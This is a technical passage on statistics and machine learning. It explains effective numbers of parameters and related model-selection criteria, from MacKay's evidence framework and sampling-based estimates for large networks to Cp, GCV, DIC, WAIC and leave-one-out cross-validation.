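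Beyond about 50 Cauchy functions, adding more left the evidence roughly unchanged, because with α and the functions' width fixed, the extra ones don't let the model produce noticeably different curves. With polynomials, the evidence rose to a maximum as MacKay added terms and then declined slowly. Extra parameters therefore lower the evidence only if they widen the range of the model's predictions.

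The evidence can also compare different kinds of model, once each has its best α. MacKay generated a second, smoother data set from a Hermite function (a polynomial times a bell curve). On this data set, the log evidence was 42.2 for Hermite functions and 27.1 for the best alternative, which makes the evidence for Hermite functions over a million times larger.

In the same comparison, a small neural network with 8 hidden neurons and 25 parameters had a log evidence of −12.6 on the data with corners, better than the Cauchy functions (−18.9) but worse than the best spline (−5.6). On the smooth data, a network with 19 parameters scored 25.7, the same as the Cauchy functions. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (MacKay, 1991) proposed using the framework to choose a network's architecture and the size and type of its weight penalty.

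In his 1992 companion paper on networks, the evidence did not at first track test error. The networks had one α for all their weights, though weights into and out of the hidden neurons play different roles and have different natural scales. Giving each group its own α, with its own γ, made the evidence agree much better with the test error.

MacKay took such a disagreement as a sign of a bad prior. His example is image reconstruction by maximum entropy, Gull's own field, where researchers got disappointing images when they finally set α by the evidence. That exposed a poor prior, and the search for replacements produced much better ones. In his view, someone who had tuned α on test images would have got a usable α and never learned that the prior was wrong. This is a good argument for computing both numbers, but a weaker one for trusting the evidence alone, since a user with no test data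 could not notice the failure.

The practical advantages are clearer. In a paper on a 1993 contest in energy prediction, MacKay points out that choosing α by the evidence requires no validation set, so all the data can go into fitting, and that α can change during training instead of requiring a separate run for each value. The gradient of the evidence is available, so one can also tune many penalties at once, whereas the number of runs in a grid search grows exponentially with the number of penalties.

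### Choosing a prior after seeing the data

A prior is supposed to describe what we believe before we see the data, but here we use the data to choose it. MacKay writes that this bothered him when he first heard the method explained.

He replies that the real prior is the whole family of priors, one for each α, together with a distribution over α itself. He takes that distribution to be flat over log α, which expresses ignorance about α's order of magnitude. Bayes' theorem then gives a posterior for the parameters that averages over all values of α, each weighted by its probability given the data. If that probability has one sharp peak, nearly all the weight falls near it, so using the peak value alone gives almost the same predictions as averaging.

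How sharp the peak is depends on γ. When few eigenvalues lie close to α, the standard deviation of log α is about

√(2/γ).

This is the usual uncertainty of a variance estimated from γ samples. In the worked example, γ = 3.32 gives an uncertainty of 0.78 in ln α, so the data determine α to within a factor of about 2.2 either way. With γ = 1,000, the uncertainty in α is under 5 per cent.

For the linear model, MacKay proves in *Hyperparameters* that when γ is large, fixing α at its peak changes the mean and variance of nearly any single prediction by only a small fraction. The exception is along the direction of the fitted vector m, where the error bars are too narrow because changing α mostly stretches or shrinks m. He corrects for this by adding the uncertainty in log α back in. He also suggests that a γ of about 3 is often enough, because predictions tend not to change much when α changes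 by a factor of e.

Other researchers had proposed reversing the steps, averaging over α first to get a single prior with no α in it and then finding the most probable parameters. This seems more faithful to Bayes' theorem because it avoids picking a value of α. In MacKay's counterexample, we measure a property of four widgets with noise of variance 1 and get readings of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Maximizing the evidence gives α = 0.124 and estimates of about ±2.8 and ±2.5. Averaging over α first gives nearly the same estimates.

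Now suppose there are four more widgets that nobody has measured. Their eigenvalues are zero, so they add nothing to γ, and the evidence method gives the same α and the same estimates as before. The other method gives an effective α of 79.2 and estimates of ±0.040 and ±0.035, with error bars of 0.11. The four unmeasured widgets, whose most probable value is zero, make it look as if the measured ones should be near zero too.

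Averaging over α first and then maximising over the parameters in effect replaces γ by k in the formula for α, and does so exactly when the prior is flat over log α with no limits. This finds the point of highest probability density, but in many dimensions the region around such a point can contain very little of the total probability. MacKay concludes that when there is a choice, one should average over the many parameters and maximise over the few quantities such as α.

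### When the peak is a poor summary

The evidence may have no maximum at any finite α. For the four measured widgets, the condition α‖m‖² = γ simplifies to α = 4/(s − 4), where s is the sum of the squared readings. If s is 4 or less, the readings scatter no more than noise alone would make them, and α goes to infinity. The method then estimates every widget's property as exactly zero, with no uncertainty, from only four readings.

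The evidence for α may also have two maxima. Suppose the well-measured directions have small coordinates and the poorly measured ones have large coordinates. Under a large α, the small coordinates are expected but the large ones require extraordinary noise, while under a small α, the large coordinates are expected but the small ones are a coincidence. MacKay tests for trouble by dividing the squared reading in each direction, in units of the noise, by its expected value, λ_i/α + 1. If the model is right, the results should look like squares of standard Gaussian numbers, and extreme values suggest that the model as a whole is inadequate.

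If γ is too small for a sharp peak, MacKay recommends keeping α as an explicit variable and averaging over it last. Several modern methods do this. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) describes one, the integrated nested Laplace approximation, which repeats the calculation on a grid of values of α. The paper's own method eliminates the ordinary parameters with a Gaussian approximation and then samples quantities like α. Averaging over α takes more computation than finding one maximum, and it gains little when γ is in the hundreds.

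### Estimating γ with millions of parameters

Each update needs γ, but with millions of parameters it is infeasible to compute either the eigenvalues or the posterior covariance S. MacKay noted that the update formulas replace the determinant in the log evidence with a trace, which is easier to estimate. He also noted that John Skilling had found a way to estimate such traces from random vectors in time proportional to k². Methods that maximise the evidence directly still need the determinant. One popular method estimates its logarithm from random vectors, but *A Majorization-Minimization with Monte Carlo Approach for Hyperparameter Estimation* (2026) points out that this estimate is biased because the method approximates the logarithm by a polynomial.

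Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, estimate γ from samples of the posterior. The variances of the n fitted values add up to σ²γ. So take a random draw from the posterior, call its deviation from the mean ζ, and see how far it moves the predictions at the training inputs. On average,

‖Φζ‖²/σ² = γ.

Drawing ζ doesn't require S either. Take a random parameter vector w₀ from the prior and a vector ε of random noise, and find the z that minimises

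‖Φz − ε‖²/(2σ²) + α‖z − w₀‖²/2.

The minimiser is S(αw₀ + Φᵀε/σ²), and its covariance is exactly S. Each sample is therefore the solution of a ridge regression on pure noise, and the gradient methods used to train neural networks can find it. Antorán and colleagues rewrite the objective so that the noise enters only through the penalty term, which often reduces the variance of the gradients.

A few samples are enough to estimate γ when it is large. In the linear-Gaussian model, the relative error of an estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of at most √(2/γ), which is about 5 per cent at γ = 700.

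They applied this to trained neural networks by linearising them. Near the trained weights, a small change in the weights changes the network's output by approximately the gradient times the change. This approximation is a linear model with one feature for each weight, and its error bars serve as error bars for the network. For classification, they also replaced the likelihood with a Gaussian of the same curvature.

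On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, one of the networks tested was small enough for an exact calculation. It had about 29,000 parameters and a γ of about 1,300. Sampling and the exact method reached the same α in about three updates. An approximation that takes less compute by ignoring correlations between weights diverged, and a common one that keeps some of those correlations converged to the wrong value.

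For ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million parameters trained on 50,000 pictures in 100 categories, γ was about 700, or one effective parameter for every 16,000 weights. The updates converged in six steps even with a single sample. With two samples, each step took 45 minutes on one processor. The resulting error bars improved the average log probability of the correct category from −1.40 to −1.07. An ensemble of five separately trained networks reached −0.90, but it was worse than the sampling method at jointly predicting the categories of several images.

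The method was hard to run on ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images. γ was about 100,000, and each update took roughly 26 hours. After six updates, α had dropped to 114 and was still falling. Continuing would have taken too much compute, so Antorán and colleagues tried a value ten times lower, 11.4, which gave better predictions. The estimate of γ is rough because the procedure had not converged. Antorán Cabiscol describes the work as the first Bayesian inference at this scale that did not assume some independence between weights.

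The method saved the most time in tomography, the reconstruction of an image from X-ray projections. Setting α for a network of about 3 million parameters took 12 minutes instead of 21 hours on scans of a walnut.

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the overall scale of some weights. The features for those weights then have arbitrary scales, so a single α for all of them makes no sense. Antorán and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the prior for each weight according to the size of its feature. When they instead gave each layer of the small network its own α, the updates did not settle within 15 steps. The precision kept growing for every layer except the last, because the last layer's features were enough to fit the data and switching the others off increased the evidence.

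### Recent variants

With a likelihood that isn't Gaussian, the curvature of the posterior changes as the parameters move, so differentiating the log evidence produces an extra term. MacKay's update leaves it out. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) makes this omission in a study of regressions with few data points, where a language model supplies a guess for each coefficient. The guesses become the centre of the prior, and the update changes to

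α = γ/‖β − m‖²,

where β here stands for the fitted coefficients and m for the guesses. If the data leave the coefficients near the guesses, α is large and the guesses carry a lot of weight, and if the data pull them away, α falls. For logistic regression the repeated updates stopped within 200 iterations in most cases, but the paper does not claim that each one raises the true evidence.

*NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same framework to score the strengths of several penalties at once, in networks that replace physical formulas that are slow to compute. In *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models*, an ensemble of networks shares one α, which the method finds by adding up γ and the squared weights over all members, then dividing the first total by the second. Some of that paper's loss functions don't correspond to any probability distribution,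 so there is no evidence to maximise, and the paper presents the formula in those cases as an analogy.

More computing time doesn't remove the error of a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. *Scalable Logistic Gaussian Process Density Regression with Kinetic Langevin Sampling* (2026) gives this as a reason to learn the prior's settings from posterior samples instead. The error depends on how far the posterior is from Gaussian, which changes with the settings, so the error can shift the location of the marginal likelihood's maximum as well as its height.

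## How does it predict the gap between training and test error?

Training error is usually too low to serve as an estimate of prediction error, which many users want even though choosing α by the evidence doesn't require one. *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (Efron, 1986) gives an example from American football. A logistic regression used distance to predict whether a player's kicks at goal would succeed, and it misclassified 31 of the 100 kicks it was fitted to. Efron estimated that its error rate on new kicks would be 1.2 percentage points higher. When he refitted the model to 20 of the kicks, the estimated gap grew to 6.6 points.

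For squared error, the average gap has an exact formula. In ridge regression it is proportional to γ.

### The optimism theorem

Suppose the n inputs are fixed and each response is y_i = f_i + ε_i, where f_i is the true mean response at input i. The noise values ε_i are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². They don't have to be Gaussian, and the f_i don't have to follow the model.

Any model fitted to these data gives fitted values ŷ_i. If we draw a fresh response y*_i at each of the same inputs, the expected average of (y*_i − ŷ_i)² is the fixed-input error. The optimism is the fixed-input error minus the expected training error.

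Efron's degrees of freedom add up how strongly each response varies together with its own fitted value over repeated draws of the noise:

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(y_i, ŷ_i).

A method that ignores the data has zero degrees of freedom, and one that reproduces every response exactly has n. The optimism theorem states that

optimism = 2σ² df/n.

To prove it, expand both squares at one input:

E(y*_i − ŷ_i)² − E(y_i − ŷ_i)² = E(y*_i²) − 2E(y*_i ŷ_i) − E(y_i²) + 2E(y_i ŷ_i).

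The ŷ_i² terms cancel, and so do the expected squares of y*_i and y_i, since the two have the same distribution. The fresh response y*_i is independent of the fit, so E(y*_i ŷ_i) = f_i E(ŷ_i). This leaves 2[E(y_i ŷ_i) − f_i E(ŷ_i)], which is twice the covariance of y_i and ŷ_i. Averaging over the n inputs gives the theorem. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that the theorem holds without any assumption about the fitting method.

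In ridge regression the fitted values are Hy. The noise in different responses is independent, so the covariance of y_i with its fitted value is σ² times the i-th diagonal entry of H. Adding these up and dividing by σ² gives trace(H), so the degrees of freedom equal γ and

optimism = 2σ²γ/n.

In the example with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 and α = 1, γ is 2.49. With σ² = 1 and 50 data points, the optimism is 2 × 2.49/50, or about 0.10. Least squares with the same four features would have an optimism of 0.16.

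A model can have a small gap between training and test error and still have a large test error. With α = 10 the optimism falls to 0.06, and it goes to zero as α grows without limit, but in that limit the model predicts zero everywhere. A rule for choosing the penalty therefore has to add the optimism to the training error.

### Mallows's Cp and Akaike's criterion

Write RSS for the residual sum of squares, ‖y − ŷ‖². Adding the optimism to the training error gives

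RSS/n + 2σ²γ/n,

which is an unbiased estimate of the fixed-input error. This is Mallows's Cp in a slightly different scaling. Mallows (1973), in *Some Comments on Cp*, traces the idea to conversations with Cuthbert Daniel around Christmas 1963 and writes that the letter C honours him. He first used it to compare least-squares fits on different subsets of the features, with the number of features p in place of γ, and then extended it to ridge regression through the trace.

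His example was a ten-variable data set on which Hoerl and Kennard had already tried ridge regression. They had judged by eye that a penalty between 0.2 and 0.3 would give stable coefficients. Mallows's plot suggested a value closer to 0.02.

Mallows warned against taking the subset with the lowest Cp. When the features are uncorrelated and n is large, this amounts to keeping every feature whose estimated coefficient is more than √2 standard errors from zero. In the worst case, the expected squared error in estimating the true means is 65 per cent higher than if one had kept all the features, because searching through subsets is a form of fitting that p doesn't include. But in ridge regression with uncorrelated features of equal scale and at least four parameters, choosing the penalty that minimises the criterion gives a lower expected error than least squares, whatever the true parameters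 are.

Cp requires a value for σ². The usual choice is the residual variance of the full least-squares fit, RSS/(n − k), which isn't available when k ≥ n.

Akaike's information criterion maximises the log-likelihood minus the number of parameters. For Gaussian noise of known variance, minus twice that quantity is RSS/σ² + 2p plus a constant, so it ranks models exactly as Cp does. Ridge regression again replaces p with γ. If σ² is unknown, one first maximises the likelihood over it, and the quantity to minimise becomes

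n log(RSS/n) + 2γ.

Akaike's criterion also applies to models such as logistic regression. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) derives it for these models from a generalised form of the covariance sum. In large samples that sum is approximately p, but the approximation can be rough. In simulations based on 200 transplant patients, the estimated sum averaged 23.1 for a logistic regression with 17 parameters.

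### Generalised cross-validation

Leave-one-out cross-validation omits each data point in turn, refits the model, and measures the error when it predicts the omitted response. For ridge regression, these errors can be computed without refitting. Craven and Wahba (1979) prove this for smoothing splines in *Smoothing Noisy Data with Spline Functions*, and the same steps work for ridge regression.

Let z be the prediction for point i from a fit without it. If we put the point back with z as its response, the fit doesn't change, because the added point already lies on it. So z is also the fitted value when y_i is replaced by z. The fitted value is linear in the responses, with sensitivity H_ii to the i-th, which gives

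z = ŷ_i + H_ii(z − y_i).

Rearranging,

y_i − z = (y_i − ŷ_i)/(1 − H_ii).

The leave-one-out error is therefore the ordinary residual, enlarged according to how much the point influences its own fitted value.

Golub, Heath and Wahba (1979), in *Generalized Cross-Validation as a Method for Choosing a Good Ridge Parameter*, found a weakness in this score. Suppose each data point measures one parameter and no other. Omitting a point then leaves no information about its parameter, so the prediction is zero for any penalty, and the score can't distinguish one penalty from another. Their remedy is to rotate the data into coordinates where every point has the same influence. This replaces each H_ii with the average, γ/n, and the quantity to minimise is

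GCV = (RSS/n)/(1 − γ/n)².

It requires no value for σ² and can be used even when k exceeds n.

Differentiating any of the three criteria with respect to ρ shows that, at the best ρ, RSS increases by twice the noise variance per unit decrease in γ. The criteria differ only in the value they use for that variance. The table applies them to the example from the evidence calculation, with 20 data points, four parameters and a least-squares RSS of 40.

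| Criterion | Noise variance in the condition | Value here | Best ρ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows's Cp | supplied by the user | 40/16 = 2.50 | 0.41 | 3.39 |
| Akaike, σ² unknown | RSS/n | 2.05 | 0.26 | 3.54 |
| GCV | RSS/(n − γ) | 2.51 | 0.42 | 3.38 |

Akaike's criterion gives the weakest penalty because dividing by n underestimates the noise. This has little effect when γ is a small fraction of n, and Golub and colleagues note that GCV and Akaike's criterion then agree. The evidence gave ρ = 0.50 and γ = 3.32 on the same data, so all four methods give between 3.3 and 3.6 effective parameters.

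Software for ridge regression often offers several of these criteria. For example, the routine from NAG, a numerical software company, can minimise GCV or the "future prediction error", which is Mallows's formula with RSS/(n − γ) in place of σ².

Golub and colleagues also prove that if the true parameters come from the prior, the penalty ρ = ασ² minimises both the average GCV score and the average fixed-input error. GCV and the evidence are then two ways to estimate the same penalty.

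Generalised cross-validation (GCV) and evidence maximisation can give different results when the prior is wrong. Golub and colleagues tested a regression with 21 data points and 10 parameters, in which some directions were almost unmeasurable. In the four runs with the least noise, GCV's squared error in estimating the true means was 1 to 10 per cent above the lowest that any penalty could achieve. Maximising the evidence over α and σ² gave errors 23 to 53 per cent above the lowest, and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation gave errors tens of thousands of times the lowest or more. They cautioned that they had tested only one design with one set of true parameters, so the results don't show how the methods rank in general.

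GCV cannot choose a penalty when all n eigenvalues of ΦΦᵀ are equal. In that case H is a multiple of the identity matrix, the factors containing γ cancel, and the score is ‖y‖²/n whatever the penalty. Li (1986) proves in *Asymptotic Optimality of C_L and Generalized Cross-Validation in Ridge Regression* that both Mallows's criterion and GCV can approach the best achievable error in large samples, but that the guarantee for GCV requires eigenvalues that vary a lot relative to their average.

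### Two expectations for the residuals

At the maximum of the evidence, the residual sum of squares equals σ²(n − γ). A calculation that holds the true parameters fixed gives a different expected value. Let f be the vector of true means. The residuals are (I − H)y, so

E(RSS) = ‖(I − H)f‖² + σ²(n − 2γ + trace(H²)).

The term ‖(I − H)f‖² is the squared bias, the error the penalty would cause by shrinking the fit even if the data had no noise. The other term is σ² times the trace of (I − H)², with the square expanded.

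In the Bayesian calculation the true parameters come from the prior, so the responses vary for two reasons, and their covariance is ΦΦᵀ/α + σ²I. With ρ = ασ², this equals (ΦΦᵀ + ρI)/α. Since I − H = ρ(ΦΦᵀ + ρI)⁻¹, the expected residual sum is

trace((I − H)(ΦΦᵀ + ρI)(I − H))/α = (ρ/α)·trace(I − H) = σ²(n − γ).

This is exact, provided that the prior in the fit is the one that generated the parameters.

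With 50 data points and σ² = 1, the four-parameter example gives 47.1 for the noise term and 47.5 for the Bayesian total. The difference is the squared bias, averaged over the prior. For a particular set of true parameters, the squared bias can be zero or any positive number. On average, dividing RSS by n − γ underestimates the noise variance by about 1 per cent if all the true parameters are zero, and overestimates it by about 3 per cent if the parameter along the weakest direction is 5 and the others are zero. The fixed-truth formula avoids this error only if we know the bias, which depends on the unknown f.

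Averaged over the prior, the expected training error is σ²(1 − γ/n), and adding the optimism gives a fixed-input error of σ²(1 + γ/n). In the example, these are 0.95 and 1.05. The optimism contains a factor of 2 because fitting γ parameters lowers the training error by σ²γ/n and raises the error on fresh responses by the same amount.

So a well-chosen penalty should leave residuals smaller than the noise. The discrepancy principle, which makes the two equal, therefore smooths too much. Craven and Wahba tested it, using the true σ², on 50 noisy points from each of three curves, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Its mean squared errors were 1.21, 1.14 and 2.02 times the lowest that any penalty could achieve. GCV's were 1.01, 1.04 and 1.42 times the lowest, without using σ².

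### Moody's extension to neural networks

A neural network's fitted values aren't linear in the responses, so it has no hat matrix. Moody (1991), in *The Effective Number of Parameters*, derived an approximate version of the optimism formula for such models, trained with or without a penalty:

expected test error ≈ expected training error + 2σ²p_eff/n.

For squared error with a penalty on the weights, his effective number of parameters is

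p_eff = ½ trace(T U⁻¹ Tᵀ).

U is the Hessian of the full training objective, including the penalty. T has a row for each data point and a column for each weight. Each entry measures how fast the derivative of the squared error with respect to that weight changes as that data point's response changes.

Changing one response changes the slopes by a row of T. The weights then move to a new minimum, by an amount that depends on U⁻¹, and this changes the fitted value. p_eff is the sum of each fitted value's sensitivity to its own response. In ridge regression, T = −2Φ and U = 2(ΦᵀΦ + ρI), so p_eff is trace(H), which is γ.

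The derivation starts from an ideal fit to noise-free data, treats the noise as a small disturbance, and keeps terms up to second order. It assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs and has a known variance, but the noise distribution can have any shape. If the variance differs between inputs, a weighted average of the variances replaces σ². The derivation follows a single minimum as the responses change, so it doesn't cover noise strong enough to send training to a different one.

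U contains the second derivatives of the network's output, each multiplied by a residual. Dropping these terms gives a simpler count, the same sum of fractions as for a linear model whose features are the network's gradients. Moody tested whether the omission matters. He generated ten training sets of 50 points from a sum of three sigmoids (S-shaped curves) with uniformly distributed noise, and fitted a model of the same form with a penalty on the squared weights. He then calculated the number of parameters the formula would need to give the measured gap between training and test error.

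The full p_eff matched that number within experimental error over the range of penalties. The simplified count matched it only when the penalty was very large. This is good evidence for the formula on a small, smooth problem whose true function has the same form as the model, but weak evidence for large networks, where U is also much harder to compute.

Moody turned the result into a criterion for choosing networks, the generalised prediction error, by replacing the expected training error with the observed one and estimating the noise variance. For a linear model, this criterion reduces to Mallows's formula. *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2026) still lists his effective number of parameters and the trace of the hat matrix among the main ways to measure how much a model extracts from its data.

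### What the theorem leaves out

The optimism is the average gap over repeated draws of the noise, and the gap on a particular data set can be quite different. Efron simulated 100 data sets of 20 points each and fitted a logistic regression to each one. His estimates of the average optimism were accurate and varied little. But across data sets, their correlation with the actual gap was −0.84, so the estimates tended to be lowest where the gap was widest. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* reports similar negative correlations for cross-validation and other estimates of prediction error, and notes that the cause seems unexplained.

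The theorem also concerns new responses at the training inputs. Moody defined test error the same way because he didn't assume that the distribution of inputs was known. In most applications the inputs are new too, and the error is usually higher because new inputs tend to lie further from the training data.

Cross-validation estimates this new-input error, whereas Cp estimates fixed-input error, so comparing them is not straightforward. In Efron's simulation of straight-line fits to 20 points, the mean squared error of Cp as an estimate of fixed-input error was 0.35, against 1.60 for leave-one-out cross-validation. As estimates of new-input error, their mean squared errors were 1.71 and 1.47. The two kinds of error differ only modestly in this example, but Patil and colleagues show that they can be far apart in high-dimensional problems, even when the model fits its training data perfectly.

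## How is it measured when the posterior has no closed form?

Most of the formulas for γ so far need a matrix, such as the hat matrix or the posterior covariance. But researchers fit most Bayesian models by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that return a few thousand parameter vectors drawn from the posterior. These models usually have no hat matrix, so researchers have to estimate γ from the draws.

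### Mean deviance minus deviance at the mean

Spiegelhalter, Best and colleagues (2002), in *Bayesian measures of model complexity and fit*, start from the deviance,

D(θ) = −2 log p(y | θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters. A lower deviance means a better fit. Fitting usually pushes the deviance below its value at the true parameters, and the size of the drop measures how far the estimate has adapted to the noise. Nobody knows the true parameters, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues replace them with draws from the posterior and average:

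p_D = (posterior mean of the deviance) − (deviance at the posterior mean).

The sampler has usually computed the likelihood of every draw already, so p_D takes one more evaluation, at the average of the draws.

For the linear model with known noise, p_D equals γ. The deviance is ‖y − Φw‖²/σ² plus a constant. Write each draw as w = m + u, where u has mean zero and covariance S. Then

‖y − Φw‖² = ‖y − Φm‖² − 2(y − Φm)ᵀΦu + uᵀΦᵀΦu.

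The first term on the right belongs to the deviance at the mean, so it cancels in p_D. The second averages to zero because u does. The third equals trace(ΦᵀΦuuᵀ), and the average of uuᵀ is S, so

p_D = trace(ΦᵀΦS/σ²).

Since S/σ² = (ΦᵀΦ + ρI)⁻¹, this is the trace of the hat matrix, which is γ.

For other models the same steps work approximately, with the curvature of the minus-log-likelihood at the posterior mean replacing ΦᵀΦ/σ². Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that p_D plays the role of γ in MacKay's formulas for α and σ², but they recommend sampling α and σ² with the other parameters. The noise variance then counts as a parameter too, and under a weak prior it adds about 1 to p_D.

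The deviance information criterion (DIC) is the deviance at the posterior mean plus 2p_D. In the linear model with known noise, this equals RSS/σ² + 2γ plus a constant, so DIC ranks models exactly as Mallows's Cp does. Plummer (2006), in *Comment on Article by Celeux et al*, stresses that DIC is meant to find a parsimonious description of the data, not to identify the true model.

### How many cosmological parameters could the data support?

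Kunz and colleagues applied p_D, which they call Bayesian complexity, to the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. They combined the first year of WMAP satellite data with data from four other experiments and the Hubble Space Telescope's measurement of the universe's expansion rate.

All their models had four basic parameters: the density of ordinary matter, the density of all matter, the apparent size of sound waves in the early universe, and the strength of the initial density fluctuations. They added up to three more: the spectral index, which describes how the fluctuations vary with scale; the optical depth, which describes how much of the radiation scattered off electrons on its way to us; and the curvature of space.

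| Added to the four basic parameters | Parameters | p_D | Evidence relative to the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 | 4.0 | 0.0023 |
| curvature | 5 | 5.0 | 0.00015 |
| spectral index | 5 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| optical depth | 5 | 4.8 | 17 |
| curvature, spectral index | 6 | 6.0 | 0.06 |
| curvature, optical depth | 6 | 5.6 | 0.68 |
| spectral index, optical depth | 6 | 5.5 | 42 |
| all three | 7 | 6.2 | 1 |

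The largest model has seven parameters and a p_D of 6.2 ± 0.1, so the data could constrain about six. Kunz and colleagues concluded that only five were necessary, the basic four and the optical depth. Adding the spectral index raised the evidence by a factor of only 2.5, which they considered too little to require it. The resulting six-parameter model has the same parameters as today's standard model of cosmology.

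p_D helps to interpret such a small change in the evidence. If adding a parameter changes neither the evidence nor p_D, the data are too weak to measure it, and one can't conclude much. If p_D rises and the evidence barely moves, the data did measure the parameter and found little need for it. The spectral index is closer to the second case, since p_D rose from 4.8 to 5.5. Curvature is clearer still: the data could measure it, and including it lowered the evidence every time. That result depends partly on the prior, which allowed a wide range of curvatures, but halving the range would only have doubled the evidence for the curved models.

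The quoted error on p_D covers only sampling noise. Kunz and colleagues warn that a single point summarizes some posteriors poorly, such as long, banana-shaped ones.

### When the posterior mean is a bad summary

If the log-likelihood is concave, the average deviance is at least as large as the deviance at the posterior mean, so p_D can't be negative. With other likelihoods, it can be. Spiegelhalter and colleagues give an example with one reading from a Cauchy distribution centred on θ, where the prior gives θ = 0 a probability of 1/11 and θ = 3 a probability of 10/11. A reading of 0 is ten times as probable under θ = 0, so the posterior gives each value a probability of one half. The posterior mean is 1.5, a value with zero prior probability. The deviance at 1.5 is 2.36 and the average deviance is 2.30, so p_D is −0.05.

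p_D also changes if we describe the same model with different parameters, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of a logarithm. Take a single count from a Poisson distribution whose rate has an exponential prior with mean 1. If the count is 1, the formulas of Spiegelhalter and colleagues give a p_D of 0.54 when we average the rate and 0.47 when we average its logarithm. If the count is 9, far from what the prior suggests, they give 0.92 and 0.50. In their calculations for binomial and Poisson data the parameterisations agreed reasonably well unless the prior and the data conflicted. Using posterior medians removes the problem for transformations of one parameter at a time.

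In hierarchical models we must also choose which parameters to count, a choice Spiegelhalter and colleagues call the focus. Suppose each patient in a study has a personal average, drawn from a population distribution. We can count the personal averages as parameters, or integrate them out and count only the parameters of the population distribution. The first count suits predictions for the same patients, and the second suits predictions for new ones. *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models* (2018) explains that the first count is larger because, even if the data contribute little to each personal average, the sum runs over hundreds or thousands of them.

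### Counting one data point at a time

In 2010 the statistician Sumio Watanabe introduced the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which avoids the posterior mean altogether. For each data point, average the likelihood p(y_i | θ) over the draws and take the logarithm. The sum over data points is the training score. To correct its optimism, WAIC subtracts

p_WAIC = Σ (posterior variance of log p(y_i | θ)).

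The effective number of parameters can be estimated from a table of log-likelihoods with a row for each posterior draw and a column for each data point. The estimate is the sum of the column variances. It is never negative and doesn't depend on the parameterisation.

Leave-one-out cross-validation gives a third count, p_loo, which is the training score minus the score when the model predicts each data point from the others. Refitting the model n times would be slow, but the existing posterior draws can be reweighted instead. Removing y_i from the data divides the posterior by p(y_i | θ), up to a constant, so each draw gets the weight 1/p(y_i | θ). A few draws that make y_i very improbable can then dominate the result. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, fit a Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy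 tails, to the largest 20 per cent of the weights and replace them with smoother values from the fit. The fitted shape parameter, Pareto-k, also indicates when the estimate may be unreliable, and they recommend refitting the model without y_i if Pareto-k exceeds 0.7.

For the linear model with known noise, all three counts depend on the leverages, the diagonal entries of the hat matrix. Averaged over data sets generated by the model, a data point with leverage h adds h to p_D, h(1 − h/2) to p_WAIC, and h/(1 + h) − ½ log(1 − h²) to p_loo. The last column of the table shows the actual gap, h/(1 + h), between the training score and the score on a fresh response at the same input.

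| Leverage | p_D | p_WAIC | p_loo | Actual gap, same input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.477 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.495 | 1.304 | 0.474 |

When every leverage is small, all three sum to about γ. They differ at high leverage because they correct different things. p_D corrects predictions made from a single point estimate. WAIC corrects predictions averaged over the posterior, which already allow for some of the uncertainty, and it concerns new responses at the old inputs. Leave-one-out removes the data point, so a point that was the main source of information about its own prediction adds a lot to the total.

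Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, show both situations with real data. Their regression of vote share on economic growth in 15 US presidential elections has three parameters: an intercept, a slope and the noise level. The effective number of parameters was 3.0 by p_D, 2.7 by p_WAIC and 2.9 by p_loo. Their other example has eight data points, each an estimate of how much a coaching programme raised test scores at one school.

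| | Separate effect for each school | One common effect | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_D | 8.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| p_WAIC | 4.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| p_loo | undefined | 0.5 | 1.8 |

With separate effects, every school has a leverage of 1. p_WAIC is then half the number of parameters, which is the right correction for predicting a new result at the same school. p_loo doesn't exist, because the other seven schools provide no information about the eighth. Vehtari and colleagues therefore warn against overinterpreting p_WAIC as a measure of complexity. They also found it unreliable when any variance in the sum exceeds 0.4.

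### Models with several equivalent descriptions

In some models, very different parameter values make identical predictions. p_D can fail badly for these models, but WAIC still works, and Watanabe proved that it agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation in large samples. The same theory provides another measure of complexity, the learning coefficient.

Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh (2026), in *A Parameterization-Invariant DIC*, simulated factor analysis, where a hidden trait drives six observed scores. Reversing the sign of all six effects leaves the predictions unchanged. They ran four chains of draws on each data set, and each chain tended to settle on one sign. When the chains disagreed, the posterior means fell between the two solutions and fitted the data very poorly. Over 1,200 data sets, p_D averaged −1,307 for a model with 18 parameters, while p_WAIC and p_loo both averaged 17.4. p_D was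 negative in exactly the 1,065 data sets where the chains disagreed, so a negative value is at least a useful warning.

Mixture models, which divide a population into classes, have the same problem in a less obvious form. Xiao and Rabe-Hesketh generated data from two classes and fitted models with one to four classes. An extra third class could merge with either of the real ones, and different chains merged it differently. p_D was negative only in models with too many classes, where it fell as low as −166 even after they had corrected for chains that swapped the class labels.

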